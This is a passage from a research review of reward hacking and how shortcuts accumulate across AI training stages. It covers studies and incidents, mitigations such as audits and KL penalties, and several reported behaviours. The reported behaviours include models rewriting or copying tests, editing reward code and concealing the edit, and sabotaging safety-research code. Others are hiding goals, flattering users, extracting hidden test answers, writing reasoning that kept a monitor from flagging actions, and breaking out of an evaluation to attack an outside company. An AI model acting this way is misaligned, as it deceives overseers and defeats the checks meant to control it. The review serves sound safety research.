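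Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up how far the growth in proxy reward exceeded the growth in true reward over the run. The total was 31 for the least cautious policy, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most cautious. They say this is because cautious training makes a policy's responses less varied, so later training has fewer ways to improve them and quickly finds errors in the reward models.

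The evidence for this is weak. Each setting was run only once, and three unrelated numbers would fall in this order one time in six. The value of $\beta$ also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the starting policy wasn't the only difference between the runs. The measurements also provide little support for the proposed mechanism, because the three policies had almost the same entropy before the second stage (between 0.81 and 0.82). A proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with $\beta$, the reverse of what the explanation requires.

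The damage measure is also unreliable when a policy's starting reward is zero, because it divides each reward by its starting value plus a constant of about 0.0000001. For the least cautious policy, the gap between proxy and true reward fell as low as −3 million. A gap that large would result if the policy had answered nothing correctly at the first evaluation and later reached about 36% accuracy. The measure ignores negative gaps, so after such a start almost any correct answer would reduce the recorded damage at that point to zero. The policy's low damage score may therefore reflect an unlucky first evaluation.

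The idea is plausible, since Wolf and colleagues also found that policies with little variety were hard to repair. Testing it would require keeping the second-stage penalty constant, running each setting several times and using a measure that still works when accuracy starts at zero. So far, Sahoo and colleagues have shown at most that caution in one stage may not protect the next.

### Shortcuts on new tasks

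The researchers also used the number-game experiments to measure whether cheating spread to other tasks. They gave programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, to models trained on the game, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. They then used a language model to judge whether each program that passed the visible tests had cheated, for example by returning the expected answers instead of computing them. Human reviewers mostly agreed with its judgements.

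For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of passing programs that cheated rose from 4% before training to 41% after fine-tuning and RL. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and reached 17% after RL. The rates on harder problems from LeetCode were lower, between 10% and 14%.

These figures are hacked shares, so they can rise because honest solutions become rarer, and training on a number game could easily make a model worse at ordinary programming. But if the amount of cheating had stayed constant, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would have had to lose about 94% of its honest solutions for its share to rise from 4% to 41%. Some of the increase therefore very likely comes from more cheating. Also, when the researchers penalised cheating more heavily in the number game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%.

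In the number game the models had mostly rewritten the test, but on HumanEval they copied answers from it. *Countdown-Code* therefore argues that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit tests rather than one technique. That seems reasonable for programming problems with visible tests, which resemble the number game quite closely, but the experiments didn't measure whether the models also cheated at tasks without code.

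In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) looked at a wider range of tasks. In one, the model records sales and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones. In another, it has to summarise a set of articles, one of which is missing, and can earn full marks by making up a summary. They tested four pairs of open models, each made up of a model and a later version trained with RL for reasoning.

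The later version gamed the tasks more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, gaming roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on the others. The larger increase on coding tasks is consistent with transfer from RL training that relied heavily on mathematics and code.

The comparison can't show that rewarded cheating caused the increase. The developers didn't publish how often the models had cheated during training, and some earlier versions were too weak to carry out certain exploits. A more capable model would therefore have gamed more of these tasks even if its training had rewarded only honest work.

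The Olmo 3 pair showed the smallest increase. Unlike the other starting models, the earlier Olmo version had already been fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the later versions in two of the other pairs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues think this explains why RL changed it less. It may have learned some of those models' tendency to game tasks, along with their way of reasoning, before its own RL began.

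In *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, IBM researchers built four training tasks with loopholes. In one, the model reported whether its own answers were correct and faced only occasional checks. In another, it could edit the field that held its score. Models that had learned to exploit one task often exploited others too, and also learned new exploits faster. When the researchers fine-tuned a student model on the output of a cheating teacher, the student cheated more as well.

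The faster learning matters for repeated rounds because if developers fix one loophole and continue training from the same weights, the policy may find the next loophole sooner than a fresh model would. But IBM Research gives no rates, so the size of the effect isn't clear. The student experiment also covers only one step from teacher to student. To measure accumulation over generations, researchers would have to use each student as the next teacher several times in a row.

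Good training at an earlier stage may not stop a later stage from teaching shortcuts. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave GPT-OSS 20B three stages of character training, meant to instill stable values or rules, and then trained it with RL on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's hackable coding environments. They tested it on other programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a program could pass only by cheating. The model still cheated on these tasks despite its character training.

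### From shortcuts to other misconduct

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied whether small shortcuts lead to more serious ones. They trained a model on a sequence of increasingly gameable tasks, in which it earned reward first by agreeing with users' political views, then by flattering them, and later by editing a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. In the final task, which was not used in training, the model had access to the code that calculated its reward.

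The model edited this code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also changed the tests in a way that concealed the edit. A model that had not gone through the sequence never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers retrained the model not to game the early tasks, it edited its reward less often but still sometimes did.

Editing the reward is partly a shortcut on a new task, since it would have raised the model's score. Concealing the edit is closer to a new kind of misconduct. Both behaviors were very rare, and the researchers had designed each task to lead naturally to the next.

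In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They rate the evidence on reward hacking as "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards a risk but has serious limitations. Their reasons include the low rates of reward hacking and the lack of confirmation under natural conditions. They considered models released up to mid-2025, so the rating doesn't cover the much more capable models of 2026.

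MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). In one version of the experiment, they continued a model's pretraining on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then ran RL on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. At the point in training when the model learned to use the hacks, its scores on several tests of other misconduct became sharply worse.

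In one of these tests, the researchers asked the model to help with code for a safety research project to detect reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, it deliberately wrote code that would have made the project less effective. It also cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide its real aims. The coding environments had rewarded none of this behavior, so it is evidence of new kinds of misconduct, not just shortcuts on new tasks.

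MacDiarmid and colleagues then added a stage of RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in conversations afterwards but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. A developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

The experiment shows that realistic environments can produce this spread, but the model had already learned about the hacks from documents. Yudelson and Ivanov didn't give their models this information, and the models learned to hack without becoming severely misaligned. Golechha and colleagues used documents and prompts that described the loopholes, and found some wider misconduct in open models. Knowing about the hacks could be part of the cause, perhaps because a model that reads about cheating also learns what kind of character cheats. But the studies also differ in their models, environments and training methods,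 so comparing them can't establish whether this knowledge contributes.

If the documents' portrayal of cheating matters, a more favourable portrayal might prevent the wider effects. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One article described how AI safety researchers had come to value models that find exploits. The model then went through RL on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by ending the program early or by returning the expected answers. A control model was trained on a version of the environment without the loopholes.

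The documents did not protect the model from wider misalignment. The idea that cheating is acceptable may protect the model only if it is in the prompt while the model is cheating, as in the permissive prompts covered in a later section. Another possibility is that the model learned to repeat the documents' claims without applying them to its own behaviour.

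## What developers and outside testers have seen in released models

In controlled experiments, one training stage has introduced a shortcut that the next stage amplified. It is harder to tell whether this happens in commercial models. The case a developer has explained in most detail involves a mostly harmless habit.

### How creature words spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1 and users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases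 didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't say how often either word appeared.

Mentions of "goblin" rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced most of them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions included using playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

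The instructions could explain part of this difference, since a model might mention goblins simply because its prompt asks for playfulness. OpenAI therefore examined the rewards by comparing reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Under GRPO, higher scores would give these outputs larger advantages, but OpenAI doesn't name its algorithm or report how much higher they scored.

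OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions also rose without it. The company tracked both rates during training and found nearly the same relative increase. The absolute increases could still have been very different, such as a rise from 1% to 4% of responses with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.04% without it. We would expect similar relative increases if training strengthened one tendency that affects responses with and without the prompt, because adding a fixed amount to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability by about the same factor whatever its starting probability.

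The last part of OpenAI's account covers its search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, which found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company describes a loop in which the reward makes the words more common in rollouts, some rollouts become fine-tuning data, and the next model learns the habit from them. By the filtering arithmetic in the theory section, even a small advantage at each pass could add up, but OpenAI measured only some of the steps in this loop.

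| Link | What OpenAI reports | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favours creature words | Higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | Measured |
| Creature words become more common under the Nerdy prompt | A rising rate during training | Measured |
| The habit spreads to responses without the prompt | Nearly the same relative rise | Rise measured, transfer inferred |
| Rollouts carry the habit into fine-tuning data | Many examples with the words in GPT-5.5's data | Words found, their origin inferred |
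| That data strengthens the habit in the next model | More mentions in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 | Increase measured, cause inferred |

GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This is the best sign of accumulation in the account, because the habit outlasted the feature that had produced it. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so it may have received the same reward during its own reinforcement learning and learned the habit again without inheriting it. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by training one version with the old reward and clean data, and another with the old data and no such reward, but it doesn't report doing so. After finding the cause, it removed the reward and filtered the data.

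The goblin habit is also a debatable example of a shortcut. The developers wanted playful answers, and an answer that mentions a goblin may well be playful. The habit failed the intended goal mainly because goblins recurred across many answers, which a reward that scores one answer at a time can't detect.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

After a single update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

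OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One adjustment added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy.

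A made-up example shows how separately harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeable answer 0.3 lower than a candid one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, the agreeable answer scores 0.14 lower overall and becomes rarer. If a second change raises that weight to 40%, it scores 0.02 higher and becomes more common. The two answers score equally at a weight of 37.5%. A developer who tested each change alone could see agreeable answers decline both times. OpenAI published no weights or scores, so the example shows only that its explanation is coherent.

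The tests before release missed the problem partly because they had the same bias as the new reward. OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small group of users, who seemed to like the update, judging by measures that included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. A policy trained to get approval should do well on a test of approval, just as a policy can do well with a gold model that has the same preferences as its proxy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI also acknowledged focusing "too much on short-term feedback". Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

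For the creature words, OpenAI compared the rewards of individual outputs and found a specific signal that favoured them, but for GPT-4o it offers only an "early assessment" and no measurements of the rewards. The GPT-4o case also provides little evidence about whether sycophancy built up over successive updates. Returning to the earlier version restored more balanced responses, which is consistent with a fault introduced by one update. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training, but it gives no sycophancy rates for them, so nobody outside the company can check whether the behaviour had been growing.

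### Rates in Claude's system cards

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a document about the model's tests and safety measures. Several cards report on reward hacking, but its rate is hard to track from one model to the next because the tests keep changing.

*RL Environments*, an online overview, gives Anthropic's rates for the models of late 2025 as 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, 12.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.6% for Haiku 4.5. The next figures come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. They are for tasks with no honest solution, so a model can only cheat or give up.

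| Test | Instructions | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The hacking rates of 18.2% for Opus 4.5 and 45.0% for Opus 4.6 can't be compared, because they come from different sets of tasks, and the rate on impossible coding problems depends strongly on which tasks are chosen. The two models in the table took the same tests, and the newer one hacked less on each. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview calls it the company's most capable model to date, so in this comparison greater capability went with less hacking.

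The differences may be partly chance. All four coding rates are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 problems. In that case, 45.0% and 37.5% would differ by only three problems. Opus 4.6 also hacked more often on the computer-use tasks when it was told not to, which is either noise or a strange response to the instruction.

The later cards emphasise different measures. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, list a review of training data but no section titled reward hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on reward hacking and lying in training environments. The summaries of both cards prominently feature an automated audit of misaligned behaviour in general. On this audit, Opus 5 was Anthropic's best model so far, and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse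 than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Because the audit covers much more than reward hacking, its results can't be used to extend a series of hacking rates.

System cards also describe models after the developer has tried to fix them. A low rate of hacking could mean that little of it developed during training, or that a lot developed and Anthropic removed it.

### What Anthropic had to remove

Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model wrote these notes on other tasks too. It was also piling on disclaimers and caveats, which gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had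 learned these habits and changed the environments before resuming training.

Like the goblins, the notes to the reviewer were a habit the model learned under one kind of prompt and carried over to others. But Anthropic caught the notes during the run and restored earlier weights, so it didn't have to train an established habit out of the model.

By spring, Anthropic was building training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month in April to rebuild its systems, and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic doesn't say what share was open to reward hacking. It also reports that a model it deliberately trained on 80 hackable environments misbehaved more severely in simulations than its released models did.

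### Harder to prevent, yet less common

In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The study repeats an earlier warning that reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. It also reports that a related behaviour, *biased reasoning*, has generally declined across the company's production models. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is about to do, for example by deciding that publishing a package to a registry doesn't count as attacking the registry.

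To measure this, Anthropic built 12 simulated scenarios, ran each one five times per model, and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

| Claude model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Seven Sonnet and Opus models, from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 | About 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Mythos Preview | About 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | About 4 |
| Opus 5 | About 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 |

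The warning concerns the effort needed to prevent a behaviour, so it can be true even as the behaviour declines. A company can face more loopholes each year and still release better models if it puts more effort into finding them. Biased reasoning overlaps with reward hacking but isn't the same thing. In the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic's classifier flagged for biased reasoning, the most common form (42.1%) was deciding that the tests wouldn't check something. Another 12.7% involved looking for a loophole in the rules.

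These milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes and didn't increase during training in any of the five models Anthropic examined. In Mythos Preview they fell from 4.1% to 2.1%. If repeated reinforcement always amplified the cheating a policy already does, these rates should have risen. Anthropic infers that its environments don't directly reward biased reasoning. It cautions that the mixture of tasks differed between models, and that the mild forms may have little to do with the severe ones.

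The decline across models is hard to interpret. Anthropic built the scenarios to draw biased reasoning out of Mythos 5 and other production models, and a test designed around one model's failures can make that model look unusually bad. The newest models' low scores also depend partly on what they write in their reasoning. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes that model as among the most capable it has tested at controlling its own reasoning text, and takes this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. In the spring, Anthropic had also discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised reasoning text, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning. The improvement may be real, but the scores could also have fallen because the bias became less visible.

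Mythos 5 is an exception to the trend, and Anthropic has a partial explanation. The company trained two versions. The first included some early *alignment environments*, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. For the second, Anthropic removed these environments because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and added a penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, giving favourable reports from users more weight than a weak warning, as happened with GPT-4o. It now calls removing the environments a mistake.

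Anthropic later returned to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and continued from there with a broader set of alignment environments. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 in the released model. The released model is close to a control group because both versions came from the same checkpoint. Most changes between released models can't be compared this way.

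### Do models pass on shortcuts through the tasks they build?

Models can do a growing share of the work of building and checking training tasks. In a post on X, the user willcb claims that models which do this work pass their shortcuts on to the next round. Shortcuts would then accumulate through the tasks as well as through weights, filtered answers and reward models. A model that tends to special-case visible tests might write tests that a special case can pass, then approve the task because it rates such solutions as acceptable.

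Suppose a model builds 1,000 tasks and leaves a loophole in 100 of them. A checker with different blind spots might catch 80 of the loopholes. If the same model checks the tasks and overlooks the kinds of flaws it makes, it might catch only 20. The next policy would then train on 80 exploitable tasks instead of 20, and most of them would suit habits its predecessor already had.

The conditions for this exist. Epoch AI, a research institute, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build environments. It found that reward hacking was a top concern and that creating tasks had become a bottleneck. Liu and Hu (2026) compiled what 13 of Anthropic's system cards contain on reward hacking, and report that the company has repeatedly used its best current model to monitor the training of the next. As described in the first section, DeepSeek had a model write the programs that generated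 its tests.

There is much less evidence that shortcuts pass through this channel. The closest is Anthropic's test of one of its monitors, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 instructed to look for sabotage and reckless actions. When the monitor reviewed the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. After the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the record, it flagged about 50%. One Claude model's reasoning had therefore kept another from flagging many actions that it otherwise flagged as bad. However, the monitor was reviewing an evaluation rather than checking training tasks, and the result doesn't show that the two models shared a shortcut.

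In its August account, however, Anthropic reported that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed environments that automated monitors had correctly flagged. In those cases the people were the weaker check, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer. The company's problems in the spring also have a simpler explanation than inheritance. It was building environments faster than its systems could vet them, and the growing number of tasks would have produced more unnoticed loopholes no matter who had built them.

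To test the claim, a developer could record which model or person built and checked each task, then compare how often policies exploit tasks from each source. If the claim is right, the loopholes should also match the builder's habits. Shortcuts would accumulate only if each generation built worse tasks than the last, which might not happen if more capable models write better tests. Anthropic doesn't break down its flagged environments in any of these ways, so the claim remains plausible but untested.

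### When cheating changes the measurement

Outside testers can check a released model without relying on its developer's account, but their results are hard to interpret if the model cheats on the tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

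METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard software for running agents.

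| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | – |

The three estimates are based on the same behaviour but differ by a factor of more than 20 because they count cheating differently. Suppose that in 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, the model succeeds honestly in 6, cheats in 8 and fails in 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success, so these tasks are beyond its 50% horizon in the first case and within it in the second. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves 6 successes out of 12, or 50%.

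None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating, so counting cheating attempts as failures can underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them would be fair if cheating occurred at random, but doing so left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the resulting numbers a robust measurement.

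Cheating also affects comparisons between generations of models. If a new model cheats more than its predecessor, its apparent progress depends on the scoring method, and someone who misses the cheating will mistake it for capability. METR believes that the prompts in its software and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, which is another reason not to compare its rates with those in Anthropic's system cards.

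METR also found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly. This suggests that OpenAI would have noticed more dangerous tendencies too, partly because the company avoids training against the model's reasoning. METR would be more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. That possibility makes any downward trend harder to interpret, including the decline in biased reasoning at Anthropic. The consequences also now extend beyond test scores. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

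### Who decides what the public learns

Developers choose most of what outsiders get to see. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI published its account of the goblins after users had found an instruction in its coding tool Codex telling GPT-5.5 not to mention them. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after millions of people could already see that something was wrong. Less visible shortcuts, such as writing subtly wrong programs, are less likely to prompt an explanation. We therefore can't infer from the known cases how common such feedback loops are, or whether these cases are typical.

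Independent testers also depend on the developer. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's report. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR had access to the finished model and its raw reasoning, which was enough to find the cheating. To find out which reward taught the model to cheat, METR would have needed the kind of access to training data that OpenAI's staff had when they traced the cause of the goblins.

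## Interventions that test which mechanism is at work

A developer who controls the training can remove one suspected cause of a shortcut, train again, and check whether the shortcut still takes over. If it doesn't, the cause mattered, unless removing it also stopped the policy from learning much. Honest performance is therefore as important to measure as the hacking rate.

### Labelling some of the accepted answers

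GRPO reinforces a correct answer and an accepted wrong one in the same way. If this is why shortcuts prevail over correct solutions, adding information about correctness should reverse the outcome, even with the same verifier and starting policy. Moya and colleagues tested this with *audits*, each of which shows whether one accepted response is actually correct.

The simplest way to use audits is to estimate which change to the parameters would most increase hacking, and step the other way. But correct responses and hacks depend on the same parameters, so this step can suppress both. *Projected audit correction* first removes the part of the step that would change how often the verifier accepts a response. If $g$ is the gradient of the acceptance rate and $h$ the gradient of the probability of audited hacks, the parameters move along

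$$g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The term in brackets is at right angles to $g$, so at the current policy the acceptance rate grows as fast as it would without the correction. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses.

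The earlier three-response example, with 8% shortcuts, 2% correct answers and 90% failures, shows why the projection helps. Penalising the shortcut directly raises the logit of failure 45 times as much as that of the correct answer, so the correct answer becomes rarer too. With the projection, for every three units the correct answer's logit rises, the shortcut's falls by two and failure's by one. The failure rate then stays the same, so all the probability that the shortcut loses goes to the correct answer.

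But the reward still reinforces the shortcut, and in this example $\lambda$ has to exceed about 26 before the shortcut declines. The rarer correct answers are, the more closely $h$ resembles $g$, and the less of the correction remains after the projection. If the policy never answers correctly, none of it remains, so this method can't replace a shortcut with a skill the policy lacks.

Moya and colleagues first tried the method on *contextual bandits*, simple problems in which a policy chooses from a fixed list of responses to each prompt. With a small neural network as the policy, the projected correction increased correct responses and reduced hacks throughout training. The direct correction at first reduced both correct responses and hacks. A penalty on the size of the reward gradient, which uses no correctness labels, did not stop hacks from increasing.

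The next experiment used the digit-replacement task described earlier, in which Qwen2-0.5B could copy a mostly wrong hint. These are the results on test prompts after 20 updates, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Direct correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
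| Direct correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

When a quarter of accepted responses were audited, the projected correction needed only 72 labels per run on average. The model could learn the task once some of its updates distinguished correct answers from hacks, which is strong evidence that the missing information caused the takeover. The projection mattered less, since it raised correctness sooner (85.0% after five updates, compared with 65.6% for the direct correction) but did not improve the final result.

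The conditions were favourable, though. The labels were always right, and the model had already seen correct solutions during fine-tuning. The researchers also made each correction at least as large as GRPO's step, so the correction could take effect even when every response passed and GRPO made no update.

### Penalising an internal sign of shortcuts

Wu and Tang found a way to add information about hacking without labelling any rollouts. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, one person closes support tickets without fixing the problems because a metric counts closures, and another person fixes the problems. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations over 60 pairs to get a *shortcut direction*, which correctly ordered all 20 remaining pairs.

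During training, this direction also separated hacking rollouts from others with an AUC of 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

*Advantage Modification* uses the direction to change the reward. It measures how many standard deviations $z$ a rollout's score on the shortcut direction lies above the average for its group. If $z$ is positive, the reward is multiplied by

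$$1-\alpha\,\sigma(z), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

before GRPO computes the advantages. Rollouts below the average keep their full reward. The paper says at one point that the score comes from the prompt's last token, but this would be identical for every rollout in a group, so it presumably comes from the response.

Phi-4-mini's hacking rate fell from 84.0% at $\alpha=1$ to 24.9% at $\alpha=2$, and higher values made little further difference. The formula may explain the drop. A successful hack earns 3.5, while an honest program that compiles but fails the tests earns 0.5. For a hack one standard deviation above the average, $\alpha=1$ reduces the reward to 0.94, which is still more than the honest failure earns, while $\alpha=2$ reduces it to −1.6.

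| Model | Hacking rate, without and with the method | Problems solved honestly, without and with the method | Solved honestly after training without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% → 24.9% | 1.2% → 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% → 15.1% | 1.9% → 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% → 18.1% | 11.5% → 20.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% → 16.0% | 14.0% → 24.5% | – |

For the first two models, the method recovered most of the honest performance lost to the loophole. This is further evidence of selection, because the loophole was still open. When there was no loophole, the method barely changed performance. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of problems with it and 15.2% without it, and Llama solved 6.8% either way.

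These results don't show that the shortcut direction causes hacking. When Wu and Tang removed the direction from the activations while the models generated rollouts, Phi-4-mini still hacked 72.3% of the time and Llama 53.4%. Either the direction is mostly a marker of hacking or, as Wu and Tang suggest, the models learned to hack without it.

The source of the information may not matter much either. In another comparison, the researchers penalised rollouts that seemed to Claude 4.5 Haiku to exploit the evaluator. This reduced hacking to 31.6% and 23.6%, slightly higher than with Advantage Modification, although the models solved fewer problems honestly (8.1% and 4.3%).

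The remaining hacking may come from scoring each rollout relative to its group. If every rollout in a group hacks, those below the group's average are not penalised. More generally, penalising what a monitor detects can train a policy to hide it.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL penalty adds no information about correctness, so it can slow a shortcut only by restricting change in general. Moya and colleagues show that under idealised training, if the policy starts at the reference and a fraction $p_0$ of its responses pass, its KL divergence $K$ from the reference never exceeds $(1-p_0)/\beta$. So the probability of a hack can't change by more than $\sqrt{K/2}$.

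Suppose 10% of responses pass at the start and a developer wants to guarantee that hacks rise by no more than 10 percentage points. The penalty strength $\beta$ then has to be at least 45. With a penalty this strong, the optimal policy's odds of passing are only about 2% higher than at the start, so the policy learns almost nothing, including how to solve tasks honestly.

Keeping the policy close to the base policy works better when a hack requires it to reach states it rarely visited before. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in four simulators, three of them adapted from Pan and colleagues. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the true reward ended well below the base policy's in every simulator.

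They compared KL with the $\chi^2$ divergence, applying each to the policy's action probabilities and, separately, to its *occupancy* (the visit counts defined earlier). Occupancy is hard to calculate directly, so they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's and estimated the divergence from that network's output.

The table shows how much of the possible improvement each penalty achieved. The base policy counts as 0%, and a policy trained on the true reward counts as 100%.

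| Simulator | KL on actions | χ² on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| Epidemic | 1% | 0% | 6% | 11% |
| Insulin | −3% | −8% | 81% | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 18% | 14% | 37% | 124% |

(The 124% means that the policy did better than the one trained on the true reward, which evidently hadn't found the best strategy.)

Penalising occupancy instead of actions improved the result in every simulator. The improvement was largest in the insulin simulator with KL and in the tomato simulator with $\chi^2$. $\chi^2$ occupancy penalties did better than KL ones in all four simulators, though only slightly in some. But in the epidemic simulator, the $\chi^2$ penalty avoided hacking while giving up almost nine tenths of the possible improvement. The figures somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because they use the penalty strength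 that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally can't measure. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that $\chi^2$ and occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of strengths.

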